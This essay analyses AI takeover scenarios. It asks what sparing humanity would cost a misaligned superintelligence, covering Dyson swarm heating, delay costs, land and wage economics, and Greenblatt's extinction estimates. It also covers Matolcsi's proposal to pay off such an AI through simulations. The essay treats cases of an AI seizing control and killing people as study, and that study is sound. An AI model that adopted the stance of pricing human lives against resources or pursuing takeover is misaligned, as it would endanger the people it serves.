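Ordinary solar cells would also work badly at 600 K, because they have to stay cool to be efficient, as Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* explains. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, finds that only a sphere larger than the Earth's orbit would be cool enough for the cells and still let life on Earth continue. The Earth would keep its direct sunlight, but the sphere would also heat it. According to *Kardashev's Curse?*, Shaikh's summary of the work, a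 complete swarm near the Earth's orbit would warm the planet by 140 K, enough to vaporize the oceans.

Peters proposes, as a compromise, a partial sphere at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. It would use 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, about 40% of Mercury's mass, and supply 4% of the Sun's power while warming the Earth by less than 3 K. According to pv magazine, the collectors would cover 22% of the sphere, and Peters compared the warming to the path the climate is already on. So even a swarm that never shaded the Earth could use up a heat budget meant to keep the climate roughly as it is.

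A sphere that far out has 30 times the area of one at Mercury's distance, so a collector there receives a thirtieth as much light. An AI that put all its collectors beyond the Earth would need 30 times as many for the same power. Building that many would take about five more doublings, and therefore more time.

### The Earth's rock and the Sun's mass

An AI might want matter as well as energy. By sparing the Earth, it would give up about half the mass of the four rocky planets. A swarm needs only Mercury, but for an AI that wanted more rock, the Earth would be the largest single supply in the inner solar system. Taking the Earth apart would require about 2.5 × 10³² joules, which a finished swarm would collect in a few weeks at most.

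*On Eating the Sun* argues that an advanced AI would want the Sun's mass too. The energy in a piece of matter's mass limits how much computing it can do, and the Sun holds the vast majority of the mass within four light years. The essay predicts that within 10,000 years somebody will turn at least half of the Sun into machines and fuel. Nobody knows how to do this, and the essay doesn't explain how an AI would. If it happened, humans would need another source of light. Fusing hydrogen equal to about one part in 50 billion of the Sun's mass could in principle replace the Earth's sunlight for five billion years, if no energy were wasted.

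If the AI instead left the whole Sun alone, it would give up nearly everything in the solar system. But *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts the number of stars that a civilization starting from Earth could ever affect at 10²¹ to 10²³, and the Sun is only one of them. The solar system is therefore a far smaller share of cosmic resources than the Earth's sunlight is of the Sun's output. However, it is all the AI would have for years, because the next star is more than four light years away.

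### What a delay would cost

Paul Christiano thinks the climate damage from fast industrial growth matters much more than the Dyson swarm. In the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he estimates that sparing humans would take between a billionth and a trillionth of an AI's resources, mainly because of the delay. He guesses that keeping the Earth liveable would slow an AI down for "more like a month than a year".

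He dismisses the energy stored in living things as negligible. Soares had suggested that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy that sunlight delivers to a square metre in a day, though he warned that he hadn't checked the figure for years. If Soares's figure is right, everything alive on Earth holds less energy than the Sun gives off in a thousandth of a second.

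Christiano and Greenblatt both expect a delay of less than a month, but neither shows how he arrived at that estimate. The Earth's heat budget allows a rough check. An AI that ignored human needs could run 20 to 70 times as much industry on Earth as one that stayed within the 1% budget, a difference of four to six doublings. Suppose it used all the extra industry to build its first factories in space. The more careful AI would start there four to six doublings behind, and would stay that far behind if both grew at the same rate.

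The delay would be four to six years if industry doubled every year, and three or four months if it doubled every three weeks. A one-month delay would require industry to double about once a week, which is faster than Binder's best case for an energy system. These estimates are probably too long, because industry in space could start small and grow while there was still plenty of room on Earth. Armstrong and Sandberg start theirs with a single square kilometre of panels. A delay of one month is therefore possible with very fast technology, and several years is a reasonable guess with slower machines.

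For an AI that wants as much of the universe as it can get, even several years would cost very little. The universe is expanding at an accelerating rate, and this carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach. Ord calculates that anything we do now can affect galaxies out to 16.5 billion light years, and that this radius shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year is

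3 × 1 / 16.5 billion ≈ 1 / 5 billion

About three of the 20 billion galaxies within reach move out of reach each year. Freethink's *94% of the universe's galaxies are permanently beyond our reach* gives the loss as about 160 billion stars a year. The two rates agree if there are about 10²¹ stars within reach, which is the low end of Ord's range.

At Ord's rate, a month's delay loses one part in 60 billion, and six years lose slightly more than a billionth. Christiano's range of a billionth to a trillionth corresponds to delays of five years to two days. His estimate and Greenblatt's therefore don't depend much on whether the delay is a month, since even ten months would lose less than a billionth.

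An older calculation gives a similar result. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) concluded that, for someone who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible, cutting the risk of extinction or permanent failure by one percentage point would be worth delaying expansion by more than 10 million years. This implies that a year's delay reduces the total number of such lives by less than a billionth.

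The same paper also gives the loss in absolute terms. Bostrom estimates that each second of delay in colonizing our local supercluster loses the potential for about 10²⁹ human lives, if those lives could run on computers. An AI that delayed for a month would lose about a quarter of a galaxy, and an indifferent AI would still want to avoid that.

Ord warns that his limits assume the universe's expansion will keep accelerating, and that some evidence casts doubt on the standard model of that expansion. But an AI that never left the solar system would lose a similar share of its resources by waiting a year. The Sun will shine for roughly another five billion years, so a year of uncollected sunlight is about one part in five billion of the total remaining.

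The speed of its probes could easily matter more to an ambitious AI than a month's delay. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, probes launched at 80% of the speed of light could reach about 760 million galaxies, and those launched at 99% could reach 4.1 billion. Ord notes that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it made spacecraft faster by even one part in five billion. An AI might therefore spend more than a month improving its probes, whether or not it had humans to consider.

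The hole in the swarm would barely delay the AI's expansion to other galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg's most energy-intensive launch, which sends small fusion-powered probes to every reachable galaxy, takes six hours of a complete swarm's power. If the AI kept the whole 0.7% strip empty, the launch would take less than three minutes longer.

### An AI that discounts the future

These tiny shares assume an AI that values distant times almost as much as the present. An AI might instead discount the future, meaning that it gives less weight to an outcome the later it comes. At a discount rate of 10% a year, something that happens next year counts for 1/1.1 as much as the same thing now. If all the AI's plans slip by t years, the share of their value that it loses is

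1 − 1.1⁻ᵗ

For one month, t is 1/12 and the loss is about 0.8%.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Value lost at 1% a year | Value lost at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 1 in 1.8 trillion | 0.003% | 0.03% |
| One month | 1 in 60 billion | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| One year | 1 in 5 billion | 1% | 9% |
| Six years | 1 in 830 million | 6% | 44% |

For an AI with a 10% discount rate, the loss from a month's delay would be nearly 500 million times the loss measured by counting galaxies. It would place little value on other galaxies, since they take millions of years to reach. Most of what it valued would lie in the first few decades of the swarm's operation. Leaving the 0.7% strip empty would then cost it about as much as waiting a month, so it would have good reason to use collectors that could turn edge-on.

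A discount rate far below 10% would change the result. In the notes that Redwood Research published, Greenblatt says very weak motives might not save people if the AI is so impatient that it counts a month's delay as a loss of much more than one part in a million. A discount rate of 0.0012% a year makes the loss from a month's delay about one part in a million. Governments commonly use rates of several per cent to assess public projects. Nobody knows whether a misaligned superintelligence would discount the future, or at what rate, so the claim that it loses almost nothing by delaying relies on an assumption about its goals as well as on astronomy.

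Greenblatt points out that impatience also makes a takeover less likely, because an impatient AI would care less about rewards that came mostly after the takeover and would be more willing to accept a deal from humans. If an impatient AI did take over, it would still give up a lot by waiting.

Christiano lists high discount rates among the reasons an AI might kill people. He also mentions an AI that cares about turning the Earth in particular into a giant datacentre. Leaving the Earth to humans would mean giving up what that AI wanted, however many other planets there were. A patient AI could also lose a lot from a month's delay if it had a rival that didn't wait.

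### Keeping people without the Earth

Greenblatt thinks an AI could probably keep the Earth free of catastrophic damage using less than a billionth of its resources. Keeping people alive only in a shelter would take less. Keeping them as uploads, digital copies of their brains running on computers, would take the least, perhaps around a trillionth or even less, but nobody can make an upload yet.

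He gives no separate figure for shelters, but their energy use can be estimated. If lamps and crops together turned 1% of their electricity into food energy, feeding one person, who runs on 100 watts, would take 10 kilowatts, and feeding eight billion would take 80 terawatts. This is one part in five trillion of the Sun's output and about 1/2,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Air, water and cooling would add to it, but probably not enough to change the comparison.

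Uploads could use far less. Bostrom estimates that a human brain performs at most 10¹⁷ operations a second, and that advanced technology could get 10⁴² operations a second from one star. On those figures, eight billion uploads would use about one part in 10¹⁵ of one star's computing power. An AI could also store people without running them, which would take very little. Armstrong and Sandberg allow 100 terabytes for the connections in one brain, and the most compact storage they can reasonably imagine is a diamond memory made of two kinds of carbon atom. At that density, everyone alive would fit in about 130 grams.

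The delay would probably be shorter too. An AI that preserved the Earth would have to protect the climate for as long as its industry stayed here. An AI that used shelters or uploads would only have to wait until it had built the shelters or scanned the people, and it could do some of that while its industry was still small.

An AI that cared slightly about human survival would therefore have a reason to choose a version that takes fewer resources. On Greenblatt's figures, keeping uploads and using the Earth for something else could reduce the resources needed by up to 99.9%. Whether this counts as survival depends partly on the definition. Greenblatt counts people uploaded without their consent as dead, unless they would be fine with it on reflection. Soares allows that humanity might get a small future on "a spare asteroid-turned-computer", but he calls this sort of outcome an exotic afterlife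 and describes what comes before it as death.

Security is another reason to prefer a shelter. Soares argues that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and that killing them would be easier than watching them closely enough to prevent it. Christiano replies that even a moderately advanced civilization could make the danger negligible with much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter adds that several superintelligent guards for every person would take few resources compared with keeping the person alive. They are probably right that guarding people would take few resources. But guards could watch a sealed habitat more easily than eight billion people spread over a planet, and people watched that closely would have less control over their lives than residents of most enclaves.

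An AI might therefore readily spend the resources needed to keep humans alive and still refuse to leave them the Earth. Congress did something similar to the Sioux in 1877, when it promised them rations and took the Black Hills.

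## Whether humans could pay for the land they live on

Even an AI that didn't care about people would have little reason to take their land if they could pay it as much as the land would earn in any other use, because sparing them would then cost it nothing. Comparative advantage, a result about trade associated with the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo, doesn't establish whether people could afford to stay where they are. The result is correct, and people who expect humans to live safely alongside superintelligence often appeal to it.

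### A tailor and a machine

Suppose a machine can make 12 chairs or 6 coats a day, and a tailor can make 1 chair or 2 coats. The machine is faster at both. But it gives up two chairs for each coat it makes, while the tailor gives up only half a chair. Economists say the tailor has a comparative advantage in coats.

Both sides gain if they trade one coat for one chair. Working alone, the tailor could make one coat and half a chair in a day. By making two coats and trading one, the tailor ends the day with a coat and a whole chair. The machine's owner gets a coat for one chair instead of giving up two. These gains would remain even if the machine were a thousand times faster at both jobs.

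The gains have a limit, however. The tailor makes two coats a day, which saves the machine's owner the machine time needed to make four chairs. Suppose the land that grows the tailor's food could instead power a second machine for half of each day. That machine would make six chairs, so the owner would gain more from taking the land than from getting both coats free every day. Comparative advantage shows that two parties who are both present can gain from trading, but it doesn't compare what the tailor makes with what the land that feeds the tailor could produce in another use.

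Yudkowsky objected in 2024 that the arithmetic of comparative advantage assumes everyone's labour goes on existing. Horses could still be sent to the glue factory after cars arrived, because their work was not always worth the cost of their hay. His remark about Europeans and Native Americans rests on the same point, that people's labour can be worth less than the land they live on. He added that a seller needs a buyer who is willing to buy and cannot get the same thing more cheaply elsewhere. *On comparative advantage and AGI* applies the point to jobs: no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level.

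### What one person's cropland could power

The world has roughly 1.6 billion hectares of cropland for eight billion people, or 0.2 hectares each. At 40 watts per square metre, solar panels on a person's 2,000 square metres would yield 80 kilowatts. (In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Binder gets the 40 watts from average sunlight of 200 watts, panels that are 25% efficient and further losses of a fifth.) Binder allows about one kilowatt for a robot that installs equipment in the field, so the land that feeds one person could power about 80 such robots. (This is a rough calculation from those inputs, not an estimate of Binder's.)

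The number is so large because crops use sunlight inefficiently. The plot receives 400 kilowatts of sunlight and feeds a body that uses 100 watts, which is one part in 4,000. Solar panels would turn a fifth of the same light into electricity.

A person might work 2,000 hours a year, while a robot could run for nearly all of the year's 8,760 hours. If a robot did as much in an hour as a person, 80 robots would do the work of about 350 people. An hour of the person's work would have to be worth about 350 hours of a robot's work to match what 80 robots could produce on the same land.

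Different assumptions change the number of robots considerably:

| What feeds one person | Power it could supply | Robots at 1 kW | Robots at 5 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 hectares at a sunny site | 80 kW | 80 | 16 |
| 0.2 hectares with half the sunlight | 40 kW | 40 | 8 |
| 0.05 hectares of very productive farmland | 20 kW | 20 | 4 |
| Crops under lamps in a shelter | 10 kW | 10 | 2 |

Even two robots working around the clock would put in nearly nine times as many hours as one person. The gap could be much wider for work done on computers: if machines matched the human brain's efficiency, using 20 watts each, 80 kilowatts could run 4,000 of them. People would be more likely to afford a place in a shelter than a farm, but they would still need to sell something machines couldn't supply cheaply.

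The calculation leaves out the cost of the panels and robots. An AI short of robots would gain little from another field for panels, and cropland covers only about a tenth of the Earth's land. People could probably pay for their farms easily while there was still empty desert to build on. They would have more trouble once the AI had filled the other land, which might not take long in an economy that doubled every year or two.

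### Wages when computing power is scarce

Optimists about wages point out that computing power is limited. A chip designing medicines can't teach a class at the same time, so it may make sense to leave teaching to people even if AI would do it better. *Plentiful, High Paying Jobs in the Age of AI* argues against the fear that people will become obsolete like horses. *AGI will not make labor worthless* predicts that people will keep finding profitable ways to work with automated production, as they have in the past.

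Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what limited computing power would do to wages. In his model, AI can do any job if it has enough computing power, and the supply of computing power keeps growing. The most that a worker can earn in the long run is

wage = A × C

where A is the value of what one unit of computing power produces and C is the amount needed to replace the worker. Suppose replacing a nurse for an hour would use computing power that could earn $40 elsewhere. A hospital should then be willing to pay the nurse up to $40. Average wages end up at least as high as they were before AGI, but they stop rising with the economy. Labour's share of income falls towards zero, because people's work is worth a fixed amount of computing power while the total keeps growing.

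This is reassuring only if replacing a person takes a lot of computing power. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹. On those figures, the computers equal 1,000 to 100,000 brains, which would make computing power very scarce. By contrast, Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million copies of a leading model at once, or billions of copies of more efficient open models. Those systems can't yet replace a person at every job, so the two estimates don't measure quite the same thing.

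Epoch AI also finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If the computing power needed to replace the nurse fell that fast, and the price of computing power stayed the same, the most a hospital would pay the nurse would drop from $40 an hour to about $3 within a year. Restrepo assumes such improvements eventually stop, but he has no way of knowing at what level. Whether wages in his model are comfortable or tiny depends on that level.

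His argument that average wages can't fall has a second weakness, which he points out himself. He imagines a group of workers who set up a "no-AGI zone" and produce things as they did before. They could always earn their old wages there, so jobs in the AGI economy must pay at least as much on average. But if production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land, the workers there would have to compete with the AGI economy for it. Residents of such an enclave could keep their old way of life only if they could keep the land it needs.

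### Falling wages and rising rents

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, puts land into the calculation. His essay, published by the research organization Epoch AI, uses a standard formula for an economy's output:

Y = A LᵃKᵇWᶜ, with a + b + c = 1

Here L is labour, including AI workers, K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land. A now stands for the level of technology. Suppose labour and capital both grow n-fold while land and technology stay the same. Output grows by a factor of n¹⁻ᶜ, which is less than n, so each worker produces less. In a competitive market, wages fall by a factor of nᶜ and land rents rise by a factor of n¹⁻ᶜ.

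If land earns a tenth of all income (an illustrative figure), c is 0.1, and a thousandfold increase in labour and capital would halve wages and raise rents 500-fold. If c were 0.2, wages would fall by three-quarters and rents would rise 250-fold.

Better technology could prevent the fall in wages, and Barnett thinks it might do so for many years after AGI. But he expects innovation to slow as it approaches physical limits, while land and energy remain scarce. His guess, which doesn't come from the formula, is that the chance of wages falling below what a person needs to survive is one in three within 20 years and two in three within a century.

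Before the Industrial Revolution, hunger set a lower limit on wages. If pay fell too far, workers died, and the survivors could earn more because there were fewer of them. AI workers would remove that limit because they could keep working for wages too low to feed a person, as long as those wages covered their electricity and equipment.

### A superintelligence that taxes people

Thompson drops the assumption that anyone has to respect property. In his model, a superintelligence gives human welfare no weight and wants zinc that people own. He considers four situations, each harder for people than the last.

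At first, people can still punish theft. The AI buys the zinc rather than stealing it if it expects punishment, but people will punish theft only if doing so harms them less than tolerating it. In the next case, the AI is too strong for people to punish but has equally strong rivals. If it takes everything, people move what they can to a rival's territory, so it may do better to take a little at a time.

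Then Thompson removes the rivals. A single AI with lasting control resembles a dictator who expects to rule for decades. If it seizes everything, people have little reason to produce much the following year, so it may prefer to tax them. Let S be what it gains in the year it seizes everything, s what it can take in each later year, and T the yearly tax. If next year counts δ times as much as this one, taxing is better when

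δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

With S = 100, T = 20 and s = 5, the AI has to value next year at least 84% as much as this year. Thompson thinks an AI with no natural lifespan would probably be that patient.

In the last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People can respond by producing just enough for themselves, which leaves little to steal. If the AI wants more zinc, it then has to pay for it in advance.

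Thompson shows that a selfish and very powerful AI can still gain by leaving people something. But he assumes that s is smaller than T, because after a seizure the AI can take only what discouraged people still produce. An AI that seized land could instead remove the people and use the land differently. Suppose panels and robots on that land would earn it 25 a year. Seizing would then bring in 100 in the first year and 25 in every later year, against 20 a year from taxes. Since seizing would bring in more every year, the AI's patience would not protect people.

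Going by the cropland figures, this could easily happen once land was scarce. In the long run, an AI can collect in tax only what people produce beyond their own needs, whereas the land that feeds each person could power dozens of robots. The model is more convincing for the earlier period, when the AI would have plenty of other places to build.

Competition for land also weakens Thompson's other cases. People can flee to another AI's territory, but they can't take their fields with them, and an AI that was short of land would have little reason to give them any. In the model, producing only for themselves protects people because robbing those who have almost nothing isn't worth the trouble, but they still occupy land. Punishment could still deter a seizure, though it would have to be more severe as the land became more valuable, and people would have to remain strong enough to carry it out.

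In a footnote, Thompson argues that a superintelligence would leave zinc production to people because it would have better uses for its computing power. Like the tailor example, this argument from comparative advantage leaves out the land and energy that the producers need.

He also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect of its work. He suggests that people might bribe it to stop, and that the greater the harm, the more reason they would have to find the money. But they would have to offer something worth more to the AI than what it gave up, and limiting its waste heat to keep the Earth liveable might mean giving up most of the industry it could run here. They would also need a payment that the AI couldn't just take.

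### If people own the land

If property rights hold, scarce land could make its owners rich. Korinek (2021) argues that, in the long run, land and energy are the main things an economy can't make more of, so the gains from automation go to whoever owns them. Restrepo similarly argues in a footnote that even if scarce land pushed wages down, people's total income from wages and rent would still rise, because they own the land as well as their labour.

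Someone who owned 0.2 hectares could rent it out for solar panels. By the same rough figures, the plot would yield 80 kilowatts, and growing one person's food under lamps would take 10 kilowatts. Before counting the cost of equipment, the plot's power would be enough to grow food for eight people, so an owner whose work was worth nothing could live on the rent.

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect most people to become vastly better off even if wages collapse, because they also earn income from investments. But this depends on who owns the assets, since a tenant with no savings would face both falling wages and rising rent. Barnett notes that welfare or charity could also support people, and Restrepo suggests a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource whose returns everyone shares. Such payments could keep people without property alive,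 but only as long as somebody chose to keep making them.

Owners might not stay on their land either. An owner who keeps farming gives up the rent an AI would pay, and many people would reasonably take the rent and move. An owner who refuses, and eats most of what the farm grows, may have little cash to pay property tax on land that has become hundreds of times more valuable. Allotment owners lost land in similar ways, through sales, unpaid taxes and debts, even though they held full title.

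A government could forbid people to sell or mortgage land to AIs. Similar restrictions have protected trust land on reservations since 1934. But a ban would stop owners from using much of their wealth, and it would work only as long as the government enforced it against buyers with far more money than anyone else.

Automation could weaken a government's reasons to uphold people's title to their land. Binder argues that states have had to answer to their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. A state that drew its income and its army from machines could ignore its citizens, as some rulers of oil-rich states already do. After an AI takeover, people's title to their land would depend on the AI. If rents had risen 500-fold, the AI would save 500 times as much by refusing to pay them.

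## Whether an AI would pay a small cost for humans

People who can't outbid an AI for their land, and have no court to uphold their title, can stay only if someone else bears the cost. For a patient superintelligence, that cost is probably about a billionth or less of the resources it could ever reach. Yudkowsky's 2024 essay on sunlight argues that a low cost is not in itself a reason to pay, hard as it is to believe that anyone would let eight billion people die over so little.

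Yudkowsky gets the $77 that Bernard Arnault won't give a stranger by multiplying Arnault's fortune by the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth. He isn't accusing Arnault, who runs the luxury group LVMH, of meanness. In 2019 Arnault's family and company pledged €200 million to help rebuild Notre-Dame, more than two million times the $77, presumably because they cared about the cathedral. Yudkowsky adds that handing out $77 at random wouldn't help the stranger much. Arnault could do it only 2.2 billion times before he ran out of money, and there are far more than 2.2 billion things that cost $77.

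Arnault would surely pay $77 to save eight billion lives, because he cares about them. The comparison holds for an AI that doesn't care about human lives, but it can't show whether an AI would care.

### A hundred dollars a year

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI with no concern for humans would take anything worth more than the effort of taking it. Living things store very little energy compared with the Sun, but the AI would still collect it if doing so yielded more energy than it used. Being useful would protect people only for a while. Soares thinks one big reason people keep cows is that nobody can yet turn the same matter into something more useful, and that cow numbers may collapse if laboratories learn to grow meat. Similarly, an AI that could rearrange a person's atoms into a better trading partner would gain by doing so.

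Christiano agrees that a completely indifferent AI might kill people for their resources, but he thinks this is one of the less likely ways for them to die. Sparing humans would take so little of an AI's resources that even a very weak preference about them would decide the matter. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on many odd aims, such as treating fictional characters well and honouring gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy too, and sees many ways it could come to care a little about the civilization that created it. He could understand someone putting the chance of this as low as 50%, but not as low as 10%.

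Soares replies that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem, if the caring has to last as the AI grows more capable and reflects on its goals. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Yudkowsky suggest that the human habit of picking up concerns from all around may be a quirk of our species, perhaps related to peer pressure and our tribal past.

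Humans are the only highly intelligent species we know of, and one example can't show how common concern for others is among intelligent minds. But current AI systems learn from human writing, and their makers train them to treat people well, so they have more opportunity to acquire some concern for humans than a mind picked at random would. Soares and Christiano disagree about whether that concern would survive in a superintelligence.

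### Linear and satiable preferences

Even if an AI cares slightly about humans, it may not spend anything on them. Suppose it divides its resources between a main project and humanity, and values a unit spent on humans a thousandth as much as a unit spent on the project. In symbols, it maximizes

U = x + 0.001h, with x + h = 1

where x is the share that goes to the project and h the share that goes to humans. Each billionth it moved to humans would lose it a billionth and gain it a trillionth, so it sets h to zero. Economists call this preference linear, because each extra unit is worth as much as the last. Becoming richer wouldn't change the result, and neither would raising the weight on humans from 0.001 to 0.999. An investor who is certain that one bond will pay 5% and another 4.9% has no reason to buy any of the second.

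The result changes if each extra unit is worth less than the one before. If the AI maximizes

U = ln x + w ln h

it gives humans a share of w/(1 + w). With w at one in a million, they get about a millionth of everything, roughly a thousand times what sparing them would cost. Many people probably have something like this in mind when they assume that an AI that cares slightly would spend a slight share of its resources on humans.

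A preference can also be satiable, meaning that a limited amount of something satisfies it completely. Suppose the AI gains a value of w if humans survive in decent conditions, and nothing more however much else they receive. If sparing them takes a share c of its resources, it pays whenever

w > c

If the cost c of sparing humans is a billionth and the weight w the AI puts on their survival is a millionth, the AI gains a thousand times what it gives up by sparing them. If w is a trillionth, it lets them die. Even an AI that spares humans would give them only what they need.

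The units in which an AI values lives and resources also matter. A reader commenting on the notes that Redwood Research published imagines an AI that scores killing a person at −1, giving a star to humans at +10 and using a star itself at +1,000. This AI would never give people a star. But killing everyone would score −8 billion, as much as it would gain from 8 million stars, so it wouldn't kill humanity to get the Sun. The commenter concludes that it would slow its industry to spare people.

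The low estimate of how many stars are within reach doesn't support that conclusion. The expansion of the universe puts about 160 billion stars a year out of reach, so a 26-minute delay loses 8 million, and a month's delay would lose about 13 billion. To accept a month's delay, the AI would have to value each living person at about 1.7 stars, well over a thousand times as much as in the example.

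The commenter chose these values only as an illustration, so the 26 minutes is not a forecast. But an AI that counted its gains in stars could have a seemingly substantial concern for human life and still not accept a month's delay for it. It would be more likely to accept the delay if it thought in terms of shares of its resources. Greenblatt defines a small motivation this way, as a willingness to spend around a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, however large they turn out to be. Even this slight caring is enough almost by definition, so the remaining question is how likely an AI is to have it.

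An AI might instead follow a strict rule against killing, which no number of stars could outweigh. It would then accept even a long delay if it had no other way to avoid killing people. But the rule would not necessarily protect their land, because the AI could move everyone into shelters.

### What a slightly caring AI might keep

Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, but he doesn't count replacing people with improved copies as sparing them. He compares such an AI to people who want to preserve nature. Many of them might also want to end the suffering of wild animals if they could, and the result would be quite unlike nature as it is now.

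In the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares consider a preference that sounds safe, "free people getting what they want". One AI with this preference might grant every wish within a small energy budget, including the first wish for humanity's destruction. Another might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. A third might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. They offer these as illustrations, not predictions. They argue that an AI that gives all human values a low weight might provide people with a small but good future, whereas an AI with only some human values might lack the ones that would make that future good.

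Christiano answered a similar argument from Soares by pointing to how people ordinarily help others. He argued that someone trying to help a weaker species that could talk would notice if it hated the result, and would try something else. He added that leaving people alone requires much less knowledge of their values than making them happy does. Soares replied that people might agree to every change along the way and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. But the exchange made Soares somewhat more inclined to think that an AI would keep people and warp them instead of killing them.

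The reformers who supported allotment are an uncomfortable precedent for Christiano's view, because many of them cared about Native Americans and went ahead even though Native Americans often objected. To leave an enclave alone, an AI would have to care about what the residents chose for themselves, which is a narrower preference than wanting them to exist or do well.

### Greenblatt's estimates

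Greenblatt puts numbers on the dispute. All of them assume that a takeover has happened, and all are judgements, not measurements. He thinks it about 85% likely that the AI would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, either because it cares or because someone else would reward it. He gives a 20% chance that this wouldn't be enough, for example because the AI was too impatient. The chance that the motivation exists and suffices is then

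0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68

or about 70%. He raises this a little because he sees perhaps a 30% chance of a much stronger motivation, worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources, and because some AIs might not want fast growth.

That leaves roughly a 25% chance that industrial growth kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. Hostility adds about 4 percentage points to the chance of extinction. The takeover itself adds about 5, since an AI might find it safer to kill its opponents than to disarm them. The total is about 25%. If humanity avoids extinction, he expects about 35% of people to die anyway, so the expected share of deaths is

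0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.5

Greenblatt doesn't think this should affect decisions much. He says the case for preventing a takeover is about the same whether it would kill 25% or 90% of people in expectation.

The 85% has a large effect on the result, and much of it comes from the possibility that others would pay the AI to spare humans. Greenblatt later put the chance that an AI would care enough without payment at about 35%. He thought it 75% likely that trade would give it sufficient reason, provided that it cared about such trades and nobody offered more for a different outcome. If those chances were independent and both conditions held, the chance of at least one motive would be 1 − 0.65 × 0.25, or 84%. Without outside payment, his first calculation would give 0.35 × 0.8, or 28%, so industrial growth would kill most people in roughly seven out of ten takeovers.

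The commenter who proposed the scores for stars accepts the structure of Greenblatt's argument but puts the chance that an AI would care about humans for any reason at no more than 10 to 15%. That includes only about 1% from preferences the AI acquired in training. The commenter argues that if the AI's makers had managed to give it a lasting concern for humans, they would probably also have prevented the takeover. This is a good reason to expect less concern in AIs that take over than in AIs generally. But 1% seems too low, because training could fail to make an AI obedient and still leave it with some liking for people.

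In the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. He argues that people would fight back, so they are unlikely to die passively while an AI builds factories around them. If he is right, how much danger people posed to the AI could matter more than what it would give up by sparing them.

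Greenblatt also worries that an AI might be willing to give up a little for humans but never get round to it. People and organizations almost never do a good job on extremely small priorities unrelated to the rest of their work, even when these need few resources, because somebody still has to plan and do the work. For example, probably almost nobody in Australia wanted the Christmas Island pipistrelle, a small bat that lived only on that Australian island, to die out. By early 2009 about 20 were left, and scientists urged the government to let them catch some for breeding. The government gave permission in July. In August the team found a single bat and failed to catch it, and nobody has recorded one since. Greenblatt thinks such neglect is plausible but unlikely for an AI, which might be much better at handling small tasks while it expanded.

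### Payment from simulations and aliens

The most detailed proposal for outside payment is in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024). It proposes that if people build a superintelligence that shares their goals and go on to settle much of the universe, they should run many simulations of civilizations that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations would have to be good enough that an AI that had just taken over inside one couldn't tell it from reality. If the AI left the simulated humans free and altered itself so that it could never harm them, the people running the simulation would reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it harmed people, or tried to find out whether it was in a simulation before altering itself, it would get at most a computer to run on.

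An AI that took over the real Earth would then have to consider that it might be in one of these simulations. Let p be the probability that it is. Sparing humans gains it ten planets if it is in a simulation and loses it one if it isn't, so an AI that simply wants planets should spare them when

10p > 1 − p

which means when p is more than 1/11, or about 9%. Matolcsi recognizes that delay could cost the AI much more than a planet. Allowing for aliens who might claim space in the meantime, he estimates that a year's delay would lose at most one part in 100 million of what the AI could reach. He suggests offering one part in 10 million, which keeps the odds at ten to one.

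Philosophers call this acausal trade, an exchange between parties who never meet, in which each acts on a prediction of what the other would do. People in a future that went well would give up planets so that people in a future that went badly could live. Matolcsi admits that this is a bad deal for anyone who wants only to maximize total happiness. He would accept it because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die. He also accepts a duty to make sure that all the beings in the simulations end up glad that they exist.

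Matolcsi answers three objections that Soares had made to similar ideas:

- Soares thinks the futures that go well may be too rare to pay for the rest. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, history keeps splitting into branches. If humanity's success needed 75 lucky coin flips, about one branch in 4 × 10²² would succeed, and its people could hardly afford one star for the others. With 10²¹ to 10²³ stars within reach, the arithmetic is right. Matolcsi doubts that the odds are so bad, and he would count every civilization similar to ours, not just branches that start from today.
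- The survivors wouldn't know what to offer, because one AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks. But people running a simulation could observe what the AI inside it wanted.
- The survivors might prefer to spend their planets on themselves. Matolcsi replies that he would pay, and that a small minority of people could afford the whole scheme.

Matolcsi's answer to the second objection is the most convincing. The third is harder to dismiss, because the AI would have to rely on a promise it couldn't enforce. He published his intention partly so that an AI might read it and take it as evidence that people would pay, but this is weak evidence about what their distant descendants would do.

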